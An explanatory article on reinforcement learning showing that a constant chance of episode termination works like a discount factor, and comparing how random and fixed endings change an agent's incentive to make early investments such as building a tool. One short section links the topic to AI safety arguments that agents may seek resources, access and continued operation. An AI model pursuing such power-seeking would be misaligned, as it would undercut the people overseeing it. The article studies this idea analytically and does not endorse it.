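# Random episode termination as implicit discounting of early investment in reinforcement learning

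## Episodes, rewards and early investment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Training usually proceeds in separate runs, called episodes, and a designer can make an episode stop at any moment without warning. A sudden stop removes any later reward that an early investment would have produced, so random stopping can teach a program to invest less. Whether it does depends largely on what random stopping is compared with, such as an endless episode or one of fixed length.

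### Agents, rewards and returns

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation, and outputs an action. The environment then produces a reward, which is a number, and moves to a new state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) gives the example of an office robot that fetches mail. The state records where the robot is, whether mail is waiting and whether the robot is carrying any. The robot's actions include moving to the next room, picking up mail and delivering it. The reward is 10 on every step when no mail is waiting and the robot is carrying none, and each action other than staying put subtracts 1 from the reward. If the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, the set-up is a Markov decision process, the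 standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning.

An agent's policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. Saying that an agent "chooses" or "prefers" something only describes what its policy outputs. Learning adjusts the policy to earn more reward over the whole run, which can mean earning less reward on the next step.

An episode is one run of the agent in its environment. Once it ends, the agent collects no more reward from it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the environment then restarting from a new initial state, with the agent typically resetting its internal state as well. The agent keeps its policy from one episode to the next but loses any tools or fuel it has gathered. Episodes often vary in length. Murphy gives the example of a chatbot conversation, whose length depends on the user's replies and the chatbot's own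 decisions. Other tasks have a set length, such as the health programmes mentioned in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which give each patient a fixed maximum number of decision points.

The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Many algorithms shrink later rewards before adding them up, using a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

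G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward on the current step, r₁ the reward on the next step, and so on until the episode ends. With γ = 1, the return is the sum of the rewards. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is called myopic. Between those extremes, the discount compounds with each step. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that the mail robot will earn in five steps adds only 5.9 to its return. Murphy gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to finish sooner. Discounting can also keep the return finite when a run never ends. A reward of 1 per step forever has an infinite total, but at γ = 0.95 the discounted total is 20.

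The same policy usually produces different returns in different episodes, because the environment or the policy itself involves chance. The value of a state is the average return an agent would collect by starting there and following a given policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy achieves a higher value. The return from the current step equals the current reward plus γ times the return from the next step, so an algorithm can work out the value of a decision one step at a time, without writing out every possible future.

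### Instrumental investment

An instrumental investment is an early action that reduces immediate reward and is worth taking only because it raises later reward. The mail robot makes one whenever it goes on its round. It picks up the mail, moves twice and delivers, with a reward of −1 for each action, and the reward of 10 per step resumes only after delivery. If the episode ended just before the delivery action, the robot would have lost 3 in reward and gained nothing.

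Researchers in AI safety care about such actions because resources, access and continued operation would help an agent achieve many different goals, if enough time remains to use them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes a leading statement of this idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and objects that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it is useful. Money serves many of a person's goals, yet most people who would like more of it do not rob banks, because they care about other things too. The time condition matters even to those who accept the idea. Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose theorems on power-seeking Thorstad disputes, state their conjecture about agents accumulating resources for the case where γ is close to 1.

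### A tool that takes time to build

In a toy problem that isolates the trade-off, an agent earns a reward of 1 on every step of ordinary work. It can instead stop working to build a tool, which takes k steps (the set-up length), during which it earns nothing. Once the tool is ready, the agent earns 1 + g on every step until the episode ends, where g is the proportional gain over ordinary work.

Under the remaining rules, building never fails, and the tool never wears out but disappears when the episode ends. Neither working nor building affects when the episode ends. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). Building is therefore a bad investment only if the episode ends early or was too short to begin with.

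Suppose first that every episode lasts exactly 20 steps and that the agent's policy can take account of how many remain. An agent that only works collects 20. An agent that builds the tool straight away collects nothing for k steps and then 1 + g for each of the 20 − k steps left, so its return is

(20 − k)(1 + g).

Building is the better policy when this exceeds 20. Dividing both sides by 20 − k and subtracting 1 gives the condition

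g > k / (20 − k).

The right-hand side is the break-even gain, at which building and working earn the same total reward. It equals the number of steps spent building divided by the number of steps left for using the tool. With k = 15 it is 15/5, or 3, so building the tool is better only if g exceeds 3. The tool has to more than quadruple the agent's reward per step, because five steps of use must make up for a whole episode of ordinary work. A gain of 2 would give the builder 15, compared with the worker's 20, while a gain of 4 would give the builder 25.

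| Set-up length (k) | Steps left to use the tool | Break-even gain | Reward per step at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 15 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 19 | 1 | 19 | 20 |

The break-even gain rises slowly at first and then very steeply as the set-up gets longer. Lengthening the set-up from 5 steps to 10 adds 2/3 to the break-even gain, while lengthening it from 15 to 19 adds 16. With each extra step of building, the agent gives up one more step of ordinary income and has one step fewer in which to recover it. A tool that takes 20 steps to build is worthless here at any gain.

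Waiting never helps either. An agent that works for one step before it starts building earns 1 on that step but loses a step of tool use at the end, worth 1 + g, so each step of delay lowers the return by g. Take k = 15 and g = 4. Building at once returns 25, building after one step returns 21, and building after two steps returns 17, which is worse than never building. The best policy therefore depends on the number of steps left. An agent without the tool should start building with 19 or 20 steps left, but keep working with 18 left. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe this dependence on the remaining time as a general feature of tasks with a known lifetime.

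This arithmetic shows only which policy earns more. A particular learning algorithm may not find that policy, because a reward that comes after fifteen unrewarded steps is fairly hard to discover by trial and error. Successful training still pushes toward the policy that earns more.

Kaelbling and colleagues also built an example in which an agent's best choice among three branches from the start state depends on how it treats future rewards. The branches' totals match those of branches that pay 2 per step after a wait of two steps, 10 per step after five, and 11 per step after six. Over five steps, the branch paying 2 yields 6 and the others yield nothing. In an endless run with γ = 0.9, the discounted returns are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the branch paying 10 is narrowly best. The branch paying 11 has the highest average reward per step over an unlimited run. With the same rewards, lowering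 γ to 0.2 makes the branch paying 2 the best choice again.

### Discounting, time limits and random endings

Readers easily confuse three arrangements that can make distant rewards count for less, partly because textbooks explain discounting by way of the other two.

A discount factor in the objective weights rewards without ending the episode. An agent with γ = 0.95 in an endless task keeps acting and collecting reward indefinitely, but the algorithm gives later rewards less weight when it compares policies. A fixed time limit is a cap that the designer places on episode length. Every reward before the cap counts in full and there are none after it, as in the 20-step tool problem. A random ending is an event in the environment. After each step, the episode stops with some probability, called the hazard. In the simplest case, the hazard is the same at every step and does not depend on what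 the agent does. Any reward the agent has already collected counts in full.

The differences are clearest when all three have roughly the same reach. Gazi and colleagues describe discounting as a "softened" version of the fixed-length problem, with an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which for γ = 0.95 is 20. Consider a reward of 1 that falls due on the thirtieth step:

- Under a fixed limit of 20 steps, it never arrives, and the agent loses nothing by ignoring it.
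- In an endless run with γ = 0.95, it arrives for certain and adds about 0.23 to the return, since the algorithm has multiplied it by 0.95 twenty-nine times.
- With a 5% hazard and no discounting, it arrives in about 23% of episodes and then counts as a full 1.

The discounted reward and the risky one have the same expected value, and a short proof extends this result to whole streams of reward. But individual runs differ, because the endless run always reaches the thirtieth step, while most runs with a 5% hazard end before then, some after a single step. If an agent is partway through building a tool, discounting reduces the value of the payoff, while termination may prevent the agent from receiving it.

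A fixed limit also makes the best action depend on how many steps remain, which is why the agent with g = 4 should build with 19 steps left but not with 18. Under a constant hazard, an agent that has survived ten steps faces the same odds of termination as it did at the start, so the best action can depend on the state alone. Gazi and colleagues note that discounted problems share this property, and count it among the reasons discounting gives a simpler objective than a fixed length does.

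Kaelbling and colleagues list several readings of the discount factor γ, including the chance of surviving another step, an interest rate, and a mathematical trick for keeping an infinite sum finite. Murphy writes that, in general, the discount factor reflects an assumption that the interaction will end at the next step with probability 1 − γ. This seems too strong as an account of why designers discount, because a designer can set γ = 0.99 to keep the sum finite without giving the environment a 1% chance of ending at each step. Boutilier and colleagues say that discounting can suit a process that may terminate at any point, such as a robot that can break down, but they advise checking that it is appropriate to the problem.

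One training run can easily combine a discount factor γ of 0.99 in the algorithm, a cap of 1,000 steps in the simulator, and a simulated robot that occasionally breaks down. Describing the agent as having a "short horizon" doesn't identify which of the three is responsible. The cap may also have less effect than it appears to, because although some algorithms treat a cut-off as the end of all reward, others add an estimate of the reward that would have followed.

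## Why a constant chance of ending acts as a discount factor

An endless episode discounted by γ has the same expected value as an undiscounted episode that ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. For example, a 5% chance of ending after each step lowers the expected value of a distant reward by as much as a discount factor of 0.95 does. The equivalence holds for any policy and any stream of bounded rewards. One short proof weights each reward by the probability that the episode lasts long enough to reach it, and another treats the end of the episode as a state that the agent can enter.

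### Weighting each reward by its chance of arriving

Let p be the hazard and q = 1 − p the continuation probability, the chance that the episode continues after a given step. The agent always collects the first reward, r₀. It collects r₁ only if the episode continues once, which has probability q, and r₂ only if the episode continues twice, which has probability q². The probability that the episode lasts long enough for the agent to collect rₜ is therefore qᵗ. As a function of t, this probability is the survival function.

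Now suppose the environment could run forever, producing rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. A random ending keeps the front of this list and deletes the rest. To put that in a formula, let Iₜ equal 1 if the episode is still running at step t and 0 if it has ended. The total reward in the episode is

I₀r₀ + I₁r₁ + I₂r₂ + I₃r₃ + …

The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so it is enough to average each term separately. Iₜ equals 1 with probability qᵗ. If the ending has nothing to do with what the agent does or earns, the average of Iₜrₜ is qᵗ times the average of rₜ. Writing E for the average over many episodes gives

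E[total] = E[r₀] + qE[r₁] + q²E[r₂] + q³E[r₃] + …

The right-hand side is the expected discounted return of the endless run with γ = q, which completes the proof.

Averaging term by term always works for a finite sum, but this sum is infinite. If no reward is larger than M in size, the terms cannot add up to more than M(1 + q + q² + …), which equals M/p. Because this bound is finite, the order of adding and averaging makes no difference. This step can fail if rewards grow without limit. Under a 5% hazard, if rewards grow by 10% per step, the terms grow by 4.5% per step, since 1.1 × 0.95 is 1.045, and both the expected total and the discounted return are infinite.

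Some published versions group episodes by length instead. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Fox, 2016) does this for costs, and *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte, 2025) does it for rewards. An episode produces exactly one reward with probability p, two with probability qp, three with probability q²p, and so on. The third reward, r₂, appears in every episode that produces at least three, so its weight is q²p + q³p + q⁴p + … = q². With p = 0.05, this is 0.0451 + 0.0429 + 0.0407 + … = 0.95² = 0.9025.

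This argument holds for every policy, so each policy has the same score under both objectives. The same policies are therefore optimal under both.

### Treating the end as a state

The other proof adds a state, "over", to the environment. From every ordinary state, whatever the agent does, the environment moves to "over" with probability p and makes its usual move with probability q. Once in "over", it stays there forever and gives a reward of 0 on every step. (Researchers call a state with no way out an absorbing state.) No run ever stops in this version, and an episode that has ended is a run that has reached "over".

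The value of an ordinary state is the reward on the current step plus the average value of whatever comes next:

V(now) = r + p × 0 + q × (average V after a usual move)

The middle term disappears, which leaves the equation for an endless run with a discount factor of q. If an agent earns 1 on every step and the episode has a 5% chance of ending after each one, the equation is V = 1 + 0.95V, so V is 20.

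Identical equations guarantee identical values only if they have a single solution. Suppose two sets of values both satisfy the equations, and let D be the largest gap between them at any state. Subtracting one set of equations from the other cancels the rewards and leaves a gap of at most q × D at every state, so D ≤ qD. Since q is less than 1, D must be 0, and the two sets of values are the same.

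Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, express the same idea compactly by multiplying every ordinary transition probability by the continuation probability q. The probabilities leading out of a state then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance of ending. They also measure hazard slightly differently, as a continuous rate λ with q = e^(−λ), so a 5% chance of ending per step corresponds to λ = 0.0513.

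This approach also works when the chance of ending differs between states. Each state's equation uses its own continuation probability, so a single discount factor no longer applies to all states. The values still exist as long as every state has a nonzero chance of ending. The idea entered game theory in this more general form.

### From stopping games to discount factors

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced a kind of two-player game played over many rounds, which Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call the first general dynamic model of a game. Kalogiannis (2021) describes the rules in the lecture notes *Shapley’s Stochastic Games*. In each round the players choose moves simultaneously, and one pays the other an amount that depends on the current state and the two moves. The game then either stops or continues from a randomly drawn state. The chance of stopping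 can vary with the state and the moves, but it is never zero.

That last rule keeps the totals finite. If s is the smallest stop probability in the game and M is the largest payment, the expected total is at most M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + …, or M/s. The rule also gives each starting state a single value. We can update any guess at the values by solving one round of the game, using the guessed values for later rounds. Each update shrinks the gap between any two guesses to at most 1 − s times its previous size, so all guesses converge on the same answer. This is the gap argument from the absorbing-state proof, with s in place of p.

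In Shapley's game, the chance of stopping discounts future rewards, as γ does in modern reinforcement learning. Games that never stop need separate treatment. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* analyzed that case and noted that Shapley had assumed play would end with probability 1. Shapley's game becomes a Markov decision process with a constant hazard if every state and pair of moves has the same stop probability p and one player has no choices to make.

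For that single-agent case, Ribera Borrell and colleagues trace the equivalence to Derman (1970) and to section 5.3 of Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, identify Puterman's result as Proposition 5.3.1. It applies when the ending time follows a geometric distribution, as it does if the chance of ending is the same at every step. If that chance is 1 − γ, the expected total reward equals the discounted value for every policy and starting state.

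Equation 9 in the paper by Fedus and colleagues is a modern statement of the result. For every policy, state and action, the action's value when the agent discounts by γ in an environment with no hazard equals its value when the agent does not discount but faces a hazard rate of −ln γ. A designer who expects a robot to face a known 5% hazard can therefore train it in a simulator without breakdowns, using γ = 0.95.

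Ribera Borrell and colleagues give the result as Lemma 2.2 and conclude that infinite-horizon problems can be seen as problems that end with probability 1. Fox goes further and writes that people often mistakenly consider the discounted setting to have an infinite horizon. "Mistakenly" seems too strong, because the result shows only that the values agree. Dewanto and Gallagher make a more useful distinction between environments where γ describes something real, such as a chance of breakdown, and those where the designer has added it.

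### When a discount and a hazard act together

If an episode ends with probability p at each step and the algorithm also discounts by γ, a reward t steps away has a weight of (γq)ᵗ, where q = 1 − p. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.05, the combined discount factor is 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405.

The discount alone would give an effective horizon of 100 steps, and the hazard alone would give 20. Together they give 1/(1 − 0.9405), or about 16.8, so the hazard accounts for most of the effect. A reward of 1 on the thirtieth step is worth 0.17 with both, compared with 0.23 under the hazard alone.

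A designer can count the same risk twice. Suppose the simulator already ends 5% of episodes after each step to model breakdowns, and the designer also lowers γ to 0.95 to allow for them. The combined factor is then 0.9025, and the effective horizon falls to about 10 steps, half the intended length. The resulting policy suits a robot with a 9.75% chance of breaking down per step. This assumes that the learning algorithm treats reward after an episode ends as zero, which depends on the code.

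### Whether the ending comes before or after the reward

So far, the agent has collected each reward before the environment decides whether to end the episode. An environment can also decide first, in which case even r₀ is at risk. Every reward then has to survive one more possible ending, and the expected total becomes

qE[r₀] + q²E[r₁] + q³E[r₂] + …

This is q times the earlier total. Under a 5% hazard, q is 0.95, so an agent that earns 1 per step now expects 19 instead of 20. The same factor applies to every policy, so their ranking does not change.

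Whether each step's reward comes before or after the possible ending does matter when one of the options lies outside the episode. Suppose an agent can accept 19.5 points before the first possible ending, or decline them and earn 1 point per step. Declining earns an average of 20 points if rewards come before endings and 19 if endings come first, so the agent should decline in the first case and accept in the second.

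Published formulas also differ in their step numbering. Ribera Borrell and colleagues use an ending time N that can be as low as 0 and add up the rewards from step 0 to step N, for a total of N + 1 rewards. Fox uses an ending time of at least 1 and stops adding one step before it. Under both conventions, every episode includes the first reward. A programmer who draws the ending time using one convention and adds up the rewards using the other can lose the last reward of every episode.

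### How long a randomly ended episode lasts

Suppose an episode ends after each step with probability p, and let q = 1 − p. An agent that earns 1 per step collects a total equal to the length of its episode, so the mean length is 1 + q + q² + …, or 1/p. The half-life, the number of steps after which half of all episodes have ended, is the n for which qⁿ = 1/2, or ln 2 / (−ln q).

| Hazard (p) | Equivalent γ | Mean length (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Episodes that reach the thirtieth step |
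|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 | 3.1 | 0.15% |

The half-life is shorter than the mean episode length because a minority of very long episodes raises the mean. With a 5% chance of ending at each step, the most common length is one step, but about one episode in thirteen lasts more than 50 steps.

Ribera Borrell and colleagues also show that the expected total reward equals the mean length of an episode multiplied by the average reward per step, where the average is taken over all the steps of many episodes. If the chance of ending is the same at every step and the agent cannot affect it, the mean length is the same for every policy, so the agent can increase its expected total reward only by raising the average reward per step.

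With a constant hazard, an episode's age doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to last, unlike the age of a car or a person. At p = 0.05, the chance of lasting ten more steps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, whether the episode has just begun or has already run for 200 steps. This is because the chance of surviving t + 10 steps divided by the chance of surviving t steps is qᵗ⁺¹⁰/qᵗ = q¹⁰, which doesn't depend on t. The expected number of steps remaining is likewise always 20.

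With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward 100 steps after the start has a weight of only 0.006, but an agent that gets that far counts it in full. The original weight of every later reward also included the factor 0.95¹⁰⁰. Removing it raises all those weights by the same proportion, so a plan that was best at the start is still best at step 100. Fedus and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Strotz that exponential discounting is the only kind based solely on delay that keeps plans consistent in this way.

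### Where the equivalence breaks down

The proofs assume a constant hazard. Consider a robot with a 20% chance of failing after its first step, because of start-up faults, and a 1% chance after each later step. On the first step it can take 10 points immediately or wait one step for 11. Waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, so the robot should take the 10. If the same offer comes up later, waiting is worth 0.99 × 11 = 10.89, so the robot should wait. No fixed discount factor γ produces both choices, because the robot would wait both times if γ were above 10/11 and neither time if it were below. Weighting each reward by the probability of surviving to receive it still gives the correct expected total, but the weights are no longer powers of one number. A similar problem arises when the hazard is unknown, even if it stays constant within each episode.

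The chance of ending must also be independent of the agent's actions. Suppose a machine has a careful setting, which earns 1 per step with a 5% chance of breaking down at each step, and a fast setting, which earns 1.2 per step with a 10% chance. The careful setting earns a total of 20 on average and the fast one 12. An algorithm that applied γ = 0.95 to both and ignored the breakdowns would value them at 20 and 24, and would wrongly choose the fast setting. The survival-weighting proof fails here because the chance of reaching step t depends on the policy.

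Dewanto and Gallagher give engine failure caused by the weather and a person shutting down a robot as examples of endings beyond the agent's control. The shutdown example is weaker, because a person may be more likely to shut down a robot that misbehaves. Many ordinary tasks are designed so that the ending depends on what the agent does. Ribera Borrell and colleagues mention robots that run until they reach a target and games that stop at a certain level, and in both cases a better policy changes how long the episode lasts.

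The discount factor applies only to rewards that stop when the episode does. Suppose the agent has arranged for a payment of 10 to arrive on the thirtieth step whether or not the episode is still running. That payment is worth the full 10, but discounting for a 5% hazard would reduce it to 2.3. If the ending itself triggers a payment, a discount factor of 1 − p still works as long as the designer adds p times that payment to the reward or cost of each step, as Andrews and Vladimirsky (2013) show in *Deterministic control of randomly-terminated processes*. If the final payment is the same everywhere, it raises the value of every policy by the same amount and changes no decisions.

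A reward or penalty that depends on where the agent is when the episode ends can change the best policy. One of Andrews and Vladimirsky's examples amounts to three states in a row, where the agent can move from each to the next without penalty. The penalty for ending in the first state is 1, in the middle state 10, and in the last state 0. An agent that stays in the first state will eventually incur the penalty of 1. An agent that heads for the last state risks the penalty of 10 for one step, so if the episode has a chance p of ending at each step, its expected penalty is 10p. Crossing is therefore worthwhile only if p is below 10%. In a discounted model that left out the final penalties, every route would be equally good because there would be no other penalties to distinguish them.

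The equivalence holds for the expected total, but it can fail when the objective depends non-linearly on the total. Fedus and colleagues state the condition as risk neutrality, meaning that the agent cares only about the average. Suppose an agent can take 10 points at once or receive 1 point per step under a 5% hazard. The stream has the higher expected total, 20 points compared with 10. But if the agent must reach 10 points to succeed, it should take the immediate 10 points, because the stream reaches a tenth step only 63% of the time (0.95⁹).

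The discounted version of the problem gives different advice. In an endless run with γ = 0.95, the stream produces a discounted return of exactly 20 every time, so it clears the target of 10 without any risk. Random endings produce the same average by mixing many short episodes with a few long ones, and a target is sensitive to that spread. (The spread also makes returns noisier for a learning algorithm to estimate.)

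A target can also make the risky choice better. If the sure payment rises to 25 and the target to 30, the payment now has a higher expected total than the stream, 25 compared with 20. But an agent that takes the payment can never reach the target, while the stream reaches it 23% of the time.

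## What a random end does to the payoff of an early investment

Adding a chance of ending to a task, and changing nothing else, makes early investment less attractive, because some episodes end before the agent benefits from it. Replacing a fixed episode length with a random one that has the same average can make early investment more attractive. Both effects appear in the tool problem, where an agent gives up k steps of ordinary work, worth 1 each, to build a tool that raises its reward to 1 + g per step. Unless credited to a source, the figures that follow are calculated from the rules of this problem and of a few published examples, not measured in experiments.

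### The break-even rule under a constant hazard

Suppose an episode has no time limit and a constant hazard p, with q = 1 − p. An agent that only works collects 1/p on average. An agent that starts building at once collects nothing unless the episode survives all k steps of building, which has probability qᵏ. If it does survive, the expected number of steps remaining is again 1/p, however long the episode has already run. The builder's expected total is therefore

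qᵏ × (1 + g) × 1/p.

Building is the better policy when this exceeds 1/p. Cancelling 1/p from both sides leaves

(1 + g)qᵏ > 1,

so the break-even gain is 1/qᵏ − 1. The factor 1 + g is the tool's income as a multiple of ordinary income, and qᵏ is the probability that the agent gets to use the tool at all. With a 5% hazard and a set-up length of 15, qᵏ is 0.46. The tool has to pay 2.16 times the ordinary rate to make up for that, which is a break-even gain of about 1.16.

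With a fixed end at 20 steps, building the same tool meant giving up 15 steps of ordinary income for 5 steps of use, so the break-even gain was 15/5, or 3. With a random end, many episodes would have stopped during the set-up anyway, so the builder gives up only 10.7 steps of that income on average. A builder that finishes the tool has another 20 steps ahead of it on average, as many as it had at the start. Since 46% of builders finish, the average over all episodes is 9.3 steps of use. The break-even gain is therefore 10.7/9.3, which is again 1.16.

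The same rule gives the hazard above which a given tool stops being worthwhile, which is 1 − (1 + g)^(−1/k). A tool with k = 15 and g = 3 breaks even at a hazard of 8.8%, and a higher hazard makes it a bad investment. Andrews and Vladimirsky prove a broader version of this for problems in which the agent can always stay where it is and no move costs less than staying. In such a problem, raising the hazard can change the best action in a state from moving to staying, but never the reverse.

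If the algorithm also discounts by γ, the factor q becomes γq. With γ = 0.99, the 15-step tool needs a gain of only 0.16 to break even in an endless task, but 1.51 if the task has a 5% chance of ending at each step. With no discount and no ending, any positive gain eventually makes up for the reward lost while building the tool, although a gain of 0.01 would take 1,515 steps.

### Equal average length or equal cap

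A 5% hazard gives episodes an average length of 20 steps, so a fixed end at 20 steps is a natural comparison. A designer could also keep the 20-step cap and add a 5% hazard to it. The two comparisons lead to opposite conclusions about whether a random end raises or lowers the payoff of an early investment.

| Set-up length (k) | Fixed end at 20 steps | 5% hazard, no cap (mean 20) | 5% hazard and a cap of 20 |
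|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 15 | 3 | 1.16 | 5.12 |
| 19 | 19 | 1.65 | 33 |
| 30 | never worthwhile | 3.66 | never worthwhile |

The entries are break-even gains, so a larger number means fewer tools are worth building. The choice between a fixed and a random end hardly matters for short set-ups but matters a great deal for long ones. A 30-step tool that is never worth building with a fixed end can be a good investment with a random one.

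At equal average length, the random end never asks for a larger gain than the fixed one. To see why, write T for the length of the fixed episode and set the hazard to 1/T, so that both arrangements last T steps on average. With the fixed end, building is better when (1 + g)(T − k) > T, or

(1 + g)(1 − k/T) > 1.

With the random end, it is better when

(1 + g)(1 − 1/T)ᵏ > 1.

The two conditions differ only in the second factor, and Bernoulli's inequality, a standard result about powers, settles which is larger:

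(1 − 1/T)ᵏ ≥ 1 − k/T.

For k = 1 the two sides are equal. If the inequality holds for some k, multiplying both sides by 1 − 1/T gives (1 − 1/T)ᵏ⁺¹ on the left and 1 − (k + 1)/T + k/T² on the right. Dropping the positive last term makes the right side smaller, so the inequality also holds for k + 1, and by induction for every k. Any tool worth building before a fixed end is therefore also worth building before a random end that comes at the same time on average. When set-up takes two or more steps, the random end makes some additional tools worth building.

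The reason is that an agent cannot use a tool for a negative number of steps. If an episode lasts N steps and N averages 20, then N − 15 averages 5, whatever the spread of N. But an episode that stops after 3 steps gives the builder no tool use, rather than minus 12 steps. Counting such episodes as zero raises the average use from 5 steps to 9.3. Every episode lasts at least one step, so this makes no difference to a one-step set-up, and the first row of the table shows the same break-even gain for both endings. The endings differ only because the payoff is delayed, so a tool that an agent could buy for a lump sum and use at once would be equally attractive under either.

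The builder's gains in long episodes make up for its losses in short ones. With k = 15, only 13% of episodes last more than 40 steps, but they account for 62% of all tool use. A gain of 2 is too small to justify building under the fixed end, but under the 5% hazard the builder averages 27.8 and the worker 20. The builder still comes out ahead only in the 32% of episodes that last 23 steps or more, and it earns nothing in 54%, so someone who watched a handful of episodes would probably conclude that building was a mistake.

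Planning for the average episode leads to the same mistake. Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023) warn in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* against treating the expected length as a fixed horizon, because this fails when a few episodes are extremely long. In the tool problem, it fails even under a constant hazard. Economists face a related difficulty with schooling, which also requires a long set-up before an uncertain period of use. Sheshinski (2009) shows in *Uncertain Longevity and Investment in Education* that a rise in life expectancy isn't enough to establish that people will invest more in education, because the result also depends on how the risk of death changes with age.

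With the cap still at 20 and the hazard added, the worker's expected total is 1 + q + q² + … + q¹⁹, which is 12.8. The builder can use the tool only on the last five steps. The chances of reaching them run from 46% down to 38%, so the builder gets an average of 2.1 steps of use. To break even, the tool has to yield 12.8/2.1, or about 6.1, times the ordinary rate. The hazard cuts the worker's expected steps by 36% but the builder's productive ones by 58%, because later steps are less likely to happen. For the same reason, adding a hazard to a capped episode always raises the break-even gain, whatever the cap and for any set-up that fits inside it.

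These results are consistent because adding a hazard to a capped episode also shortens it, from 20 steps to an average of 12.8. If every episode lasted exactly 12 or 13 steps, a 15-step tool would be worthless at any gain, but here a gain above 5.12 justifies it. The shorter average discourages the investment and the wider spread of lengths encourages it, but the shortening has the larger effect in this case. Random endings therefore make an agent more short-sighted than it would be in the same task without the hazard but, for tools of this kind, not more short-sighted than it would be with a fixed end of equal average length.

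The conclusion holds even if the agent earns something while it builds. If building takes only half its working time, the break-even gains for the 15-step tool halve, to 1.5 under the fixed end and 0.58 under the random one.

This result depends on the agent maximising an average. *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* (Mitesser, Weissel and colleagues, 2007) studies a biological version of the problem in which the answer reverses. A colony of bees or wasps first raises workers, as its investment, then switches to raising the males and queens that reproduce. In the model, making the length of the season more variable brings the switch forward, so the colony invests for less time. The model measures success by the geometric mean across years, which multiplies the yearly results instead of adding them, because a bad season hits the whole population at once and the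 next generation has to grow from whatever is left. One year with no offspring makes the product zero. By that measure, building a tool under a constant hazard would score zero however large the gain, since some episodes always end during the set-up. For an agent trained on expected return, an episode with no reward only lowers the average.

### When it becomes too late to invest

The two endings also differ in when they favour investment. With a fixed end and n steps left, building is better only if (n − k)(1 + g) > n, which rearranges to

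n > k(1 + g)/g.

For a tool with k = 5 and g = 1.5, the right-hand side is 8.33, so the agent should build with 9 or more steps left and do ordinary work with fewer. With 9 steps left, building earns 10 and working earns 9. With 8 left, building earns 7.5 and working earns 8. A fixed end therefore creates a final stretch in which new investment earns less than ordinary work.

Under a constant hazard, the condition for building a tool, (1 + g)qᵏ > 1, doesn't depend on the step number, so an agent that should build on the first step should also build on the five-hundredth if it still has no tool. For the tool with k = 5 and g = 1.5, building is better at every step if the hazard is below 16.7% and at no step if it is above. With a 5% hazard, the agent's work on this tool is wasted in 23% of the episodes in which it starts building, because the episode ends before the tool is finished. An agent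 that knows when the episode will end would never leave a tool half-built. A designer who wants an agent to stop acquiring tools towards the end of a run can use a known deadline, but a constant hazard won't have that effect.

For the same reason, the bee colony should put everything into reproduction near the end of a season of known length. Mitesser and colleagues estimate that, in one species, a worker has a 95% chance of surviving each day and can provision 0.15 eggs a day. At those rates, a new worker adds more than one reproductive bee only if at least eight foraging days remain, so the colony should switch when fewer than eight are left.

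In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained agents that show the end-of-episode effect. One environment is a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move carries a penalty of 1, staying still carries none, and the episode stops after three steps. Moving towards a goal is therefore a simple investment. An agent that received the remaining time as part of its input learned to head for the nearest goal if it could get there in time, and to stay put otherwise.

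If the episode instead ended after each step with probability 1/3, it would still last three steps on average, but some episodes would be long enough for the agent to reach distant goals. An agent would do better to set out for the 20 from up to five steps away, and for the 50 from up to eight. From those distances it would usually fail to arrive, but the reward from the occasional long episode would make up for the wasted moves.

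An agent that knows when an episode will end may also stop protecting what it has. In a simulated task where a one-legged robot hops forward, Pardo and colleagues found that an agent with access to the remaining time learned a "photo finish", throwing itself forward at the end of the episode to gain a little distance and then falling. Staying upright has value only if more steps remain. When the episode has a constant chance of ending at each step, the agent never knows which step will be the last, and a fall always puts at risk the same expected number of future steps.

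In their smallest example, an agent can stay in a safe state and earn nothing, or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 for the jump and −1 on every step afterwards. With a fixed end, the best policy is to wait until the final step and then jump, for a return of 1. With a constant hazard, where the episode ends after each step with probability p and continues with probability q = 1 − p, jumping has an expected return of 1 − q/p at every step. For a 5% hazard that is −18, so the agent should never jump. Jumping is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 50%.

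All of this, including the closing stretch that a fixed limit produces, assumes that the agent can tell how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues point out that many standard benchmarks had a fixed limit but gave the agent no clock. To such an agent, a state with 2 steps left looks the same as one with 200 left, so it cannot save the jump for the final step.

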